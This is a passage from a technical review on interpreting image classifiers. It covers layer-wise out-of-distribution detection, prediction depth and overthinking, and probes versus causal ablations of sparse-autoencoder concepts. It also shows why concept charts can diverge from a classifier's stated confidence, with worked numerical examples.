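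The overlap at the last layer isn't necessarily a defect, because a classifier that recognises a dog despite the blur should have similar activations for the sharp and blurred versions. Karmacharya and colleagues count both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution, although the classes are familiar and the classifier may label the images correctly. A low score caused by early layers could lead a user to reject a correct prediction.

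SAID had a higher AUROC on every data set when it combined layers than when it used only the last layer. A nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance to similar training images, also improved when it used intermediate layers, with either autoencoder latents or raw activations. The additional information is therefore in the layers themselves and can be used without an autoencoder.

### Do the active concepts match the image?

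Karmacharya and colleagues also labeled the latents by showing GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, the training images that most activated a latent and asking it to describe what the images had in common. They then took 200 familiar images and 200 unfamiliar or altered ones for each kind of shift. For each image, GPT-5.5 judged whether the descriptions of the top three latents at each layer could apply.

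The descriptions fitted familiar images more often than images with new classes, corruptions or new styles. This gap appeared across the layers and was larger in the later ones. An unfamiliar image can therefore strongly activate latents whose names are wrong for it, and a chart of its strongest concepts would show those names with no sign of a problem.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 was told to reject a description only if it clearly did not apply, so vague descriptions such as "grid-like patterns" could pass easily. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions, which could hide some of its errors. The names also came entirely from familiar images. A latent that responds to round red shapes might be named "rosehips". That name would count as a mismatch for an unfamiliar red berry, even though the latent was responding to the same shapes.

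Karmacharya and colleagues interpret the larger gap at late layers cautiously, because a mismatch at a late layer may begin there or result from a difference earlier in the network.

### Unfamiliar images and ordinary mistakes

A detector of unfamiliar images may be no help in finding mistakes on familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues tested this with three scores. Softmax confidence uses only the output, KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images at the penultimate layer, and GRAM uses statistics of the activations from shallow to deep layers. Their AUROCs were:

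| Score | Correct vs wrong, familiar images | Correct vs unfamiliar | Wrong vs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Softmax confidence tends to be low both for familiar images that the classifier gets wrong and for unfamiliar images, so it often fails to separate the two. GRAM separates them well, but on familiar images its scores distinguish right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance. The classifier can mislabel an image whose activation statistics are normal for an ImageNet photograph.

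## At which layer does a prediction settle, and does that track confidence?

A classifier outputs its label only at the end, but researchers can work out which label each earlier layer's activations would support. For one photograph the label may be "dog" from the third layer on, while for another it may switch from "wolf" to "dog" just before the end. On average, predictions that settle earlier are more trustworthy, though there are many exceptions.

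### Getting a label from every layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict the class from one layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, computed softmax(Wh + b) from a layer's activations h and trained only W and b, so the probes could not affect the network. In ResNet-50, their error on ImageNet fell almost steadily with depth:

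| After block | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 94% | 88% | 76% | 77% | 51% | 31% |

Later blocks can't add information about the class, but they can put it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

A nearest-neighbour probe instead finds the k training images whose activations at a layer are most similar to the input's and returns their most common label. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) used k = 30. A linear probe would have been less informative for this purpose, because it could separate all of VGG16's training images after the first convolution.

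An early-exit classifier is a small classifier attached partway through a network, so that easy images can stop there and save computation.

Vision transformers allow a simpler method, because their tokens have the same length at every layer. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) multiplies intermediate tokens by the matrix that normally turns the final class token into logits. This method, which language model researchers call the logit lens, requires no additional training. In all seven transformers tested, the correct class ranked higher, on average, in later layers. In the last layer of a ViT-B/32, 61% of the patch tokens gave the correct class the highest score, although the network computes its label from the class token alone.

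This projection can miss the class at an intermediate layer, because the layer may hold it in a form that the final matrix can't decode (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In a transformer that classifies sprays of particles, the projection showed almost no sign of the class until near the end of the network. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports this result but warns against concluding that the network made its whole decision in those late layers.

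### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues define prediction depth as the first layer from which every nearest-neighbour probe returns the network's final label. The input counts as layer 0. Here are three invented photographs of dogs:

| Photograph | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final label | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a lawn | cat | dog | wolf | dog | dog | dog | dog | 3 |
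| Behind a fence | cat | cat | wolf | cat | wolf | dog | dog | 5 |
| In snow | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf | 0 |

For the dog on a lawn, "dog" appears at layer 1, but the depth is 3 because layer 2 gives "wolf". The dog in snow has the lowest possible depth even though its label is wrong, because depth measures agreement with the network's final label, whether or not that label is correct.

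Baldock and colleagues measured the depth at which predictions settle in ResNet-18, VGG16 and a plain network without convolutions, on four datasets of small images. For each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, leaving out a different random tenth of the training images each time. Each of these images was therefore used to train some networks and held out from others.

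Among new images, predictions with a low depth were more often correct and more consistent, meaning that more of the networks agreed on the most common label. The lowest agreement at each depth fell roughly in a straight line as depth increased. The depth in a single network also predicted how far 24 others would agree. But when the most common label was wrong, a low depth meant that the networks consistently made the same mistake.

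The closest result to a measurement of confidence uses the output margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, an image's depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of its margin. With K classes and a margin m, confidence lies between 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) and 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The dog photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a margin of 2, so its confidence of 0.84 falls within a possible range of 0.79 to 0.88. Predictions that settle early should therefore tend to have higher confidence. But a correlation of −0.70 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Both quantities were also averaged over 25 networks, so depth may be a poorer guide to the margin of one prediction by one network.

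Baldock and colleagues also tried changing the margin directly. They trained VGG16 to distinguish horses from deer, using a very low learning rate and a loss that stops rewarding a larger margin once the label is correct. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the probes classified the training images accurately only in the last layers. This supports a link between margin and depth, but accuracy also fell from 88% to 70%, so the new training did more than lower the margin.

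Exceptions include birds in flight against a blue sky, which settled early as airplanes and which networks nearly always got wrong. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) found similar cases in another VGG16, including a truck without a visible cabin that settled very early as a ship. They take the low depth as a sign of high confidence, which is plausible, but depth alone can't establish it. Images that settled late were sometimes labelled correctly, but the errors included airplanes whose vapour trails seem to have been mistaken for parts of a bird.

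### When an early layer is right and the last one is wrong

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six internal classifiers to each of four kinds of convolutional network, at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation. They call it overthinking when an internal classifier already gives the correct label. The later layers then usually only waste computation, but sometimes they change the label to a wrong one.

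Their main example is a VGG-16 trained on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset. They froze its weights and trained only the internal classifiers, so its final predictions stayed the same. The final prediction was wrong for 41% of the test images. For 16% of all test images, it was wrong even though at least one internal classifier was right. Across all their experiments, such cases made up to half of a network's errors.

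These figures overstate what anyone could recover, because six extra answers give six extra chances to be right and a user doesn't know which layer is right. Choosing the right layer every time would have raised the VGG-16's accuracy from 59% to 75%. Kaya and colleagues tested a practical rule that stops at the first internal classifier whose confidence passes a threshold, and it reached only 60.4%. One reason is that correct internal answers had an average confidence of about 0.3 when later layers overturned them, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers.

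Baldock and colleagues report a larger gain. For 100 images on which a ResNet-18 was right only 25% of the time, the probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. But they chose these images partly because their predictions settled early on the true class when the images were included in the training data. This selection favours images whose neighbours in the early layers have the right label, and it can't be done for a new photograph whose label is unknown.

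Disagreement between layers may still be a useful warning. Kaya and colleagues measure it by adding up the absolute differences between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier. If the final probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and two internal classifiers give (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the differences are 1.2 and 0.4, for a total of 1.6. They call the total "confusion" and rescale it using its mean and standard deviation on the training images.

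In the VGG-16, confusion averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the errors had less confusion than the average correct prediction, whereas 24% had more confidence. This comparison probably favours confusion. Confidence can't exceed 1 and averaged 0.93 for correct predictions, so well over half of them were probably above that average. A fair test would choose confusion and confidence thresholds that accept the same share of correct predictions, or compare AUROCs.

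Early exits also have some theoretical support. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, some entropy threshold lets every training image exit a ResNet with the right label by a depth that doesn't grow with the size of the network. This guarantee doesn't extend to new inputs. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) found that a text classifier already gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 at the fourth layer for about 12% of the examples.

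### Which layers' statistics resemble uncertainty?

A layer's activations can also be used to estimate uncertainty without predicting a label. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) models each class's training activations at a given layer as a mixture of five bell curves. If a new image's activations are improbable under this model, the network may not have learned enough to classify it. More training data can reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and the paper estimates it from how evenly the classes could account for the activations.

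When handwritten digits were rotated or noise was added to photographs of house numbers, early layers quickly marked the images as unfamiliar. Deeper layers reacted more gradually, much like two established methods for estimating uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles (groups of separately trained networks). Deeper layers also did about as well as softmax entropy at finding predictions likely to be wrong, while early layers sometimes did badly.

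For detecting unfamiliar images, the best layer depended on the kind of change, as it did for SAID. These are some of the AUROCs for ResNet-18:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| House numbers | House numbers turned by 90° | 61.5% | 91.8% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 4.2% | 73.6% | 72.3% |

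An AUROC of 4.2% means that the house numbers almost always scored as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 test images at layer 1. Layer 34 avoids this failure, but it has only ten values, as many as there are classes. Its similarity to established measures is therefore weak evidence that the hidden layers hold information about uncertainty that the output lacks.

### Newer results, mostly from transformers

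A ViT-B/16 can recognize the correct class at an earlier layer and become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, trained the network further on blurred ImageNet photographs and used its class token to compute class scores at every layer. On new blurred photographs, the correct class began to score highest at an earlier layer, on average, than before the extra training. With the strongest blur in training, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, while the expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.054 to 0.055.

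Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was between 59.5% and 70.3% before the extra training and between 69.8% and 80.8% after it. These ranges barely overlap, so average confidence almost certainly rose. But this compares two versions of a network, not images that settle early and late within one version. Gao and colleagues also recorded when the correct class first ranked highest, even if another class later overtook it, so their measure is not prediction depth.

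Overthinking may be less of a problem in vision transformers, at least when images differ from the training set. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of their layers, using images with changes such as noise or misleading colours. For ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the penultimate one by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points on four data sets. For vision transformers, the difference was between −0.2 and 1.3 points on three data sets. Because the classifiers were trained on the changed images, the gains show what information the layers retain, but not how often a correct prediction at an intermediate layer becomes wrong by the final one.

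Overthinking also occurs in models that combine images and text. *FREE* (2025) reports it in BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) trained probes to predict when such models should decline to answer. On three of four data sets, the probes worked best at intermediate layers and worse near the output. These results seem to conflict with Postels and colleagues' results for deep layers, though the two are hard to compare because the probes were trained for this task and the models generate text.

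### A late decision can still be a confident one

Prediction depth depends on which class leads at each layer, while confidence depends on how far it leads at the end. Suppose there are only two classes, and a probe gives these gaps between the dog and wolf logits:

| Photograph | Block 3 | Block 6 | Block 9 | Block 12 (output) | Settles at | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint lead throughout | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Block 3 | 0.55 |
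| Late reversal | −1 | −2 | −1 | 4 | Block 12 | 0.98 |

Something like the late reversal seems to happen in real networks. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) maps the activations of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 in two dimensions. Cats and dogs remained closely connected until the second-to-last layer examined, and formed separate clusters only at the output. Some cats ended up in the dog cluster, and the network misclassified them with high confidence.

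The layer at which a class seems to settle also depends on the probe. In the same VGG network, linear probes reached nearly their full test accuracy by layer 30 of 60, but the map still showed considerable overlap between classes at that layer. A chart label such as "settles at layer 30" is therefore incomplete unless it names the probe.

A probe's success, like a concept activation, doesn't show that later layers use the information. Vilas and colleagues tested this on a ViT-B/32 by removing patch tokens in the order of their class scores. In some inner layers, linear probes could often identify the class better than the projection did, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's accuracy. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that in language models, later layers can overwrite a leading answer and may rely on information that never appears as the leading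 answer.

### Concepts don't settle in the same way

Classes compete, so one leads at every layer, and that class can be compared with the network's final label. Concepts such as fur and grass can both be present, and the network outputs no final answer for either, so saying that a concept "appears" at a layer requires choosing a threshold on a scale that is comparable across layers.

A concept can also fade after the class is clear. Hoyt and Owen examined a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing and accessories, where "bag" is a single class. Bags were already well separated from most other classes at layer 17, the first layer they examined. Until layer 49, the bags formed two distinct groups, one of bags whose handles stood well clear of the body and one of clutches and satchels. The groups had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by the last layers. The training loss does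 not reward distinguishing kinds of bag, so the network could lose the distinction without making more errors.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) found a similar decline when a linear probe used a vision transformer's activations to estimate how far away parts of a scene were. The probe's average error was lowest at layer 8, at 0.88 metres, and rose to 0.99 metres at layer 12. A concept's activation may therefore fall near the output only because the network no longer needs the concept in that form, even while the top class's lead over the others is growing.

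## Does an active concept take part in the decision?

A concept can be strongly active and make no difference to the label, as grass did for the dog logit in the earlier three-channel example. Showing that a concept took part in a decision takes more than its activation. The possible claims form a ladder, with the easiest to establish at the top:

| Claim | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
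| The concept can be read from the layer | Train a probe on the activations | The network may not use what the probe reads |
| The output is sensitive to the concept | Nudge the activations along the concept vector | The vector may point partly towards another concept |
| Removing the concept changes the output | Set its activation to zero or replace it | The removal may create activations that no photograph produces, or other evidence may be enough without the concept |
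| Removing it changes the output as predicted, and little else | Compare with removing similar concepts | The result holds only for the images and comparisons tested |

A chart of concept activations supports only the claim in the top row.

### Information that the network doesn't use

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. They used linear probes to test whether the count could be read from a single token. They also used activation patching, copying a token from one image's run into another's at the same layer, to see whether the predicted count changed.

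In the last layers, probes predicted the count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token had no effect on the network's prediction. This is partly because the network computes its label from the final class token. Probes were much less accurate in the middle layers, yet copying an object's token there from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The one-object image already had the same object in the same place, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the two-object image.

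The task is artificial, but the same mismatch occurs in larger models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction with a very strong effect on the output. A probe on that direction was only 54% accurate at identifying which of two tasks the model was doing, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. So a weak concept activation doesn't prove that a direction is unimportant, either.

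### A vector that leans towards another concept

Sensitivity tests depend on the concept vector representing the concept it is labeled with. A vector is entangled if it also responds to a second concept, which can happen when the two concepts appear together in the example images.

Suppose a layer has two channels. The first is 4 for a red shape, the second is 4 for a triangle, and each is 0 otherwise. The vector for "red" is the average activation of the red examples minus that of the random images, rescaled to length 1. None of the random images is red and a quarter are triangles, so the random images' average activation is (0, 1).

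| | A quarter of the red examples are triangles | All the red examples are triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of red examples | (4, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Difference from random images | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Vector for "red" | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "Red" score of a blue triangle, (0, 4) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Sensitivity of a logit with weights (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 |

The network is the same in both columns, but with the second vector, a blue triangle gets a positive score for red. The logit in the last row also seems sensitive to red, although it depends only on triangles.

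Nicolson and colleagues found this pattern in a small network trained on images in which only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in somewhat similar directions, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour isn't part of that class's definition. When the training images combined colours and shapes freely, only stripes and triangles had high scores at several layers.

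The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red. It didn't need red to recognise them, but red could still have raised the logit a little, because anything red in those training images was certain to be a triangle. Testing concepts one at a time can't show whether it did, because this also flags concepts that are only correlated with each other or with the outcome, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) note in *ICON Decomposition*.

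### Removing a concept without breaking the network

Removal is a more direct test, but it can put the network into a state that real inputs never produce. Suppose the fur and ear channels are equal in every photograph, and a later unit computes ReLU(ear − fur − 1), which is subtracted from the dog logit. The unit is at 0 for every photograph. If both channels are at 3, setting fur to 0 raises the unit to 2 and lowers the dog logit by 2. This makes fur look as if it supported "dog", although the whole drop came from a unit that no photograph activates.

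Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this a hidden pathway. They built a small network in which an intervention changes the label as expected, but only through such a pathway. They also found that three common kinds of intervention on language models, including replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, moved activations away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that it invalidates earlier results.

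Zero is often a poor replacement value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes taking the replacement from another real input as more principled. Even then, the mix of original and replaced values can be unnatural. For example, if a layer has two channels whose values always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, one input could give (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Combining the first channel of one with the second channel of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, farther than any real input reaches.

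Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, edit a photograph to remove one cue, such as the water behind a bird, and run both versions through the classifier. They then copy the edited version's activations at one layer into the original run, but only at the positions where the cue was. Suppose the "waterbird" logit is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If copying at an early layer lowers the logit to 5.5, it removes 2.5 of the 3 points the water added, or 83% of the cue's effect. If copying at a late layer lowers the logit only to 7.7, it removes 10%.

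In ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, this share fell and stayed low for 86% to 93% of the image–cue pairs, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other positions. Some loss is unavoidable in the transformer, because its final prediction uses only the class token, but the same thing happened in ResNet-50. So a classifier may have relied on what a patch showed even if removing that patch at a late layer has no effect.

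The bottom row of the ladder also requires the effect to be specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) defines ablation specificity as the drop in the targeted feature divided by the average change in all the other features. If removing "stripes" lowers the stripes feature by 4 and changes the others by 0.5 on average, the ratio is 8. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the ablation damaged the features in general.

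### Blurring an aircraft and suppressing a latent

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, June 2026) compares removing part of the picture with removing a concept inside the network. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt to recognise 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder turned the activations at each of the last stage's 7 × 7 positions into 8,192 latents.

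Sharma chose eight latents that seemed to represent recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. One test blurred the patch, or a 3 × 3 block of patches around it. The other set the latent to zero, either at that position or at all 49 positions. The controls blurred a random region of the same photograph or suppressed a random latent.

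| Change | Drop in correct class's logit | Same, random control | Labels changed | Same, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Sharma measured the drops after suppression against reconstructions with the latent left in, so they don't include distortion from the autoencoder. Suppressing the latents had more effect than suppressing random ones, so they pass the removal test, but barely. Suppressing them never changed a label and lowered the average confidence by less than 0.001.

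How much confidence falls depends partly on how sure the classifier already was. With two classes, reducing the gap between their logits by 0.113, the average for suppression everywhere, lowers a confidence of 0.99 by about 0.001 but a confidence of 0.50 by 0.028. Logits are therefore the better measure here, and the effect was small even in logits.

### Three explanations for the small effect

Sharma's explanation is that the classifier recognises an aircraft from many latents, so removing one leaves enough evidence in the others. Later layers probably didn't compensate for the loss, since little more than averaging and the final classifier comes after the measured stage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that something similar can happen in a simplified network, where inserting one component changes a decision but removing any single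 component doesn't.

If this is right, removing latents in groups should have a much larger effect, as it does in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed selected sets of latents together, and accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. Random sets of similarly active latents served as the control. Sharma proposes group removal as future work for the aircraft classifier.

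The dictionary could also be at fault. The autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, but it may have split "landing gear" among many latents. Its sparsity penalty was light, equivalent to a λ of about 0.001 in the earlier formula. A penalty that small would shrink a latent whose concept vector has length 1 by only 0.0005, whereas blurring the 3 × 3 block lowered the latents' activations by 1.6 on average. Many latents may therefore have been active at once, each representing a small part of a concept. Good scores on standard tests wouldn't rule this out. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with parts set at random and left untrained came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when probes used five latents at a time.

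Third, the region may matter for reasons unrelated to the latent. Blurring the landing gear also blurs the engine above it and the outline of the fuselage. The random regions are a weak control for this because some must be sky or runway. The results for individual latents also support this possibility. Blurring around the latent for flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism) had the largest effect of the eight, lowering the logit by 5.8 and changing 54% of labels. Suppressing that latent everywhere had the smallest effect, 0.012. Across all eight latents, the two effects had a rank correlation of −0.07. Eight is a small number, but the correlation should be clearly positive if the latents were the main reason their regions mattered.

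I expect all three explanations to be partly true. The experiment does show that a latent's heatmap can mark an important region even when the latent itself hardly matters. Han and colleagues found with CaFE that the marked region may not even be what activates the latent.

### How reliable are the latents?

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues reported low interpretability scores for vision autoencoders. The language model that described the latents and predicted their activations could have caused the low scores, so the researchers gave 16 people the same task for two latents, "branches" and "water". The people's predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the real activations, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model's predictions.

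The language model was therefore no worse than people at this task, at least for two latents with clear subjects. Its scores on individual images also tended to agree with the people's, with a correlation of 0.62. But that correlation is based on only 14 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the usual measures don't directly test whether latents match meaningful concepts, so they can't replace this kind of scoring.

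A latent's effect can also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) studied three settings that used either DINOv2 or a similar network called SigLIP, and trained five autoencoders on the same layer in each setting. Li paired latents from different autoencoders by the similarity of their concept vectors, removed each member of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, compared with none when one autoencoder's vectors were random.

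Latents with similar vectors may still have different effects when removed, because they may be active on different patches. Li measures the mismatch at the layer itself as 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across patches, and r is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. With c = 0.96, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the mismatch is 0.46, well above the limit of 0.25, even though the vectors are nearly identical. A mismatch above this limit predicted failure in the full test very well. If Sharma retrained the aircraft autoencoder, removing the closest match to the landing gear latent could have quite a different effect from removing the original.

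Someone can also deliberately manipulate concept explanations without changing the classifier's predictions, as Brown and Kvinge show in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

### What a concentrated pattern can leave out

If a concept's activation differs from its importance, activation can be concentrated in a few concepts while the evidence for the class is spread across many. Suppose an aircraft photograph activates "fuselage" at 8 and twenty small details at 0.1 each. Each unit of fuselage activation adds 0.1 to the correct class's logit, and each unit of a detail's activation adds 2. Fuselage then contributes 0.8 to the logit, and the details together contribute 4.

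| | Fuselage | Twenty details together |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 2 |
| Share of activation | 80% | 20% |
| Contribution to logit | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Share of contribution | 17% | 83% |

The participation ratio of the activations is 1.6, so the pattern looks highly concentrated. Removing the fuselage lowers the correct class's logit from 4.8 to 4.0, and removing any one detail lowers it by 0.2. If the runner-up class has a logit of 3, neither removal changes the label, but removing all twenty details does, because it lowers the correct class's logit to 0.8. A chart of the strongest few concepts would leave out most of what decided the class, and removing concepts one at a time wouldn't reveal the omission.

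The aircraft results suggest that a strongly active concept can have little effect on the decision. Sharma picked the eight latents from the 100 with the strongest activations on their top patches, yet suppressing even the most influential one everywhere lowered the logit by only 0.24 on average.

Simplifying the chart can make the problem worse. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that simplifying an explanation for the reader inevitably makes it less faithful to the network's computation, and that a fixed list of concepts can miss important parts of that computation. One can check for such omissions by rebuilding the layer from the charted concepts alone and running the rest of the network. In the example, the correct class has a logit of 4.8 with the details but only 0.8 with the fuselage alone.

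## Why can the internal pattern and the stated confidence come apart, and do viewers notice?

In ResNet-50, two photographs that produce exactly the same 2,048 averages must get the same confidence, because the final weights turn those averages into logits and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The complete activations of an earlier layer also determine the confidence, since everything after that layer is fixed arithmetic. So if two predictions have the same concept chart but different confidences, either the chart leaves out part of the activations or something changed the probabilities after the logits were computed.

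### Changing the confidence after the logits

Temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a classifier, divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before softmax. Guo and colleagues choose T on held-out images to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

With T = 2, the dog photograph's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, so the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The label is still "dog", because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. Every hidden activation also stays the same, so the same concept chart could accompany either confidence.

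Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own scaling factor, but the factors came out nearly equal. Most of the miscalibration they measured therefore came from one overall scale, which has little to do with the concepts in a particular photograph.

### Equal logits from unequal patterns

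Suppose each of four concepts adds 1 to the dog logit per unit of activation. A photograph with concept activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and another with (1, 1, 1, 1) both get a dog logit of 4. The effective number of concepts is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. If the other classes' logits also match, the classifier gives both photographs the same confidence, although the evidence is concentrated in the first and diffuse in the second.

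The other logits need not match, because the same concepts can also support a rival class. In this table, the dog weights are always (1, 1, 1, 1) and the cat logit is always 1, but the wolf weights vary:

| Wolf weights | Confidence in "dog", (4, 0, 0, 0) | Confidence in "dog", (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| (0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.94 | 0.76 |

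The concentrated pattern can have higher, lower or equal confidence, even when the dog's concepts and their weights don't change. Viewers can't determine the confidence from a chart of the predicted class's concepts unless they also know the other classes' logits.

The comparison also depends on whether the patterns have equal totals or equal lengths. These two have the same total, but if the concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the first activation vector is twice as long as the second. At equal length, the concentrated pattern would be (2, 0, 0, 0), and its dog logit would be only 2. Vision transformers usually rescale the class token to a roughly constant length before the final linear layer, so diffuse evidence could even have an advantage in those models.

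In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues show how to measure what a chart omits. They split the last hidden layer's activations into one part for each concept and a leftover part at right angles to all of them. Because only a linear layer follows, the contributions of these parts add up exactly to the logit.

Suppose fur contributes 2.5 to the dog logit, ears contribute 1 and the leftover contributes 0.5, for a total of 4. In another photograph, fur and ears contribute the same amounts but the leftover contributes −1.5, so the dog logit is 2. If the wolf and cat logits are 2 and 1 in both photographs, the classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.84 for the first and 0.42 for the second. A chart of fur and ears would be identical for both. The leftover is not always small. In the example that illustrates the method, the concepts have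 a completeness score of 0.66, where 1 would mean that nothing is left over. At earlier layers, the logit can't be split into an exact sum like this, because the steps that follow are not linear.

### High confidence far from the training images

Confidence can also keep rising while the pattern of activation stays the same. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is inherent to networks made of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling.

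Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. If we multiply all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor, the image eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and there are finitely many of them. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the class with the highest rate eventually leads by a growing margin, and its probability approaches 1.

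For example, suppose the only classes are dog and wolf, with logits 0.5α and 0.3α. The confidence is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Temperature scaling can't prevent this increase. With T = 2, the same confidences occur at values of α twice as large.

The last layer's activations also grow at steady rates in that final region, so their shares of the total approach fixed values. If the activations are (2α, α, α), the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and the effective number is 2.8, whatever α is. A chart of shares would look the same at 55% confidence as at 99.995%, and only the total activation would show the difference.

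The theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because their pixel values are limited. It also doesn't cover vision transformers, because self-attention is not linear even within small regions. To test the idea on valid images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a factor large enough to make a classifier 99.9% confident, then brought the pixel values back into the normal range. Ordinary classifiers trained on four sets of small images were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

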